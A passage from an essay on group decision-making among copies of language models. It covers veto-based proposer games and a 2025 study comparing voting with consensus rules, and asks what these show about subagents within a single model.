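The requesting party voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer could have had 57 by offering the other compromise, but it asked for 77 and got 41. A record of the vote would show only that the second representative blocked a deal, not that it had just asked for one that would have left all three groups better off.

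Ali then gave two copies of the proposer the same payoffs, the same request and the same reminder that an offer needed three yes votes. One copy also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. Seeing these counts raised the number of agreements that benefited everyone from 6 of 60 to 31 of 60 (42 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 59). The voters, who never saw the counts, approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative who stood to lose rejected all 83 of the others.

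The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because two of the four plans helped everybody. A proposer choosing at random would have offered one of those two half the time, about as often as the proposer with the counts did. A proposer who always put the requested plan to a vote would have offered one of them in all 60 games. A proposer could also have done well by picking any plan marked with a three, without thinking about the votes.

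These committees failed because the proposer could make only one offer and ignored information it already had. If subagents struggle to agree, the cause may likewise be whatever selects the options, even when the subagents with vetoes are reasonable. A second round might have led to agreement in many of the games, as it does when a Quaker meeting returns to a question a month later, but Ali didn't test this.

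Copies with no interests of their own to defend tend to agree too easily. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues had groups of three agents, all running on the same Llama 3 model but given different expert roles, discuss test questions under seven decision rules. Under three of the rules, the agents revised one shared answer until a majority, a larger majority or all of them agreed with it. Under the other four, they voted on competing answers.

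On average, consensus scored 2.8 percentage points higher than voting on knowledge questions but 13.2 points lower on reasoning tasks. Voting's lead on reasoning was 26 points on long murder mysteries, 13 on reading comprehension and only 0.2 on the third test. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting lets agents explore several lines of reasoning, while consensus makes them check a single answer repeatedly.

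Requiring everyone to agree made little difference to the scores. On all six tests, unanimity came within about 2.5 points of a simple majority, and neither rule scored consistently higher. Discussions under consensus rules ended after 1.42 rounds on average, against 3.38 for voting, partly because the agents could start voting only after the third round. Even so, 1.42 rounds leaves little time for disagreement. With approval voting, where an agent can support as many answers as it likes, the groups failed to reach a decision 59% of the time, often because the agents had approved every answer.

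The agents agreed quickly, unlike human strangers dividing money. The agents had nothing to lose by giving way, and because they ran on the same model, they probably shared many mistakes. Having each agent draft an answer alone before the discussion raised scores by up to 3.3%. These results came from a small model released in 2024, and larger ones may be less compliant.

Experiments on copies of a model are weak evidence about the parts of one agent. Each copy is a complete agent whose role and payoff come from the experimenter's written instructions. A subagent, if it exists, gets its preferences from evolution, upbringing or training. Copies exchange messages and cast votes, whereas the parts of a network may affect its behaviour only by pushing probabilities up or down, as in the model of Lee and colleagues. If a group of copies fails to agree, each copy carries on as before, while a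 person who can't decide what to eat stays hungry. Ali's games ended after a single vote, so no representative could lose anything later by blocking. The games therefore can't show whether restraint would develop among copies of a model, let alone among the parts of a single copy.
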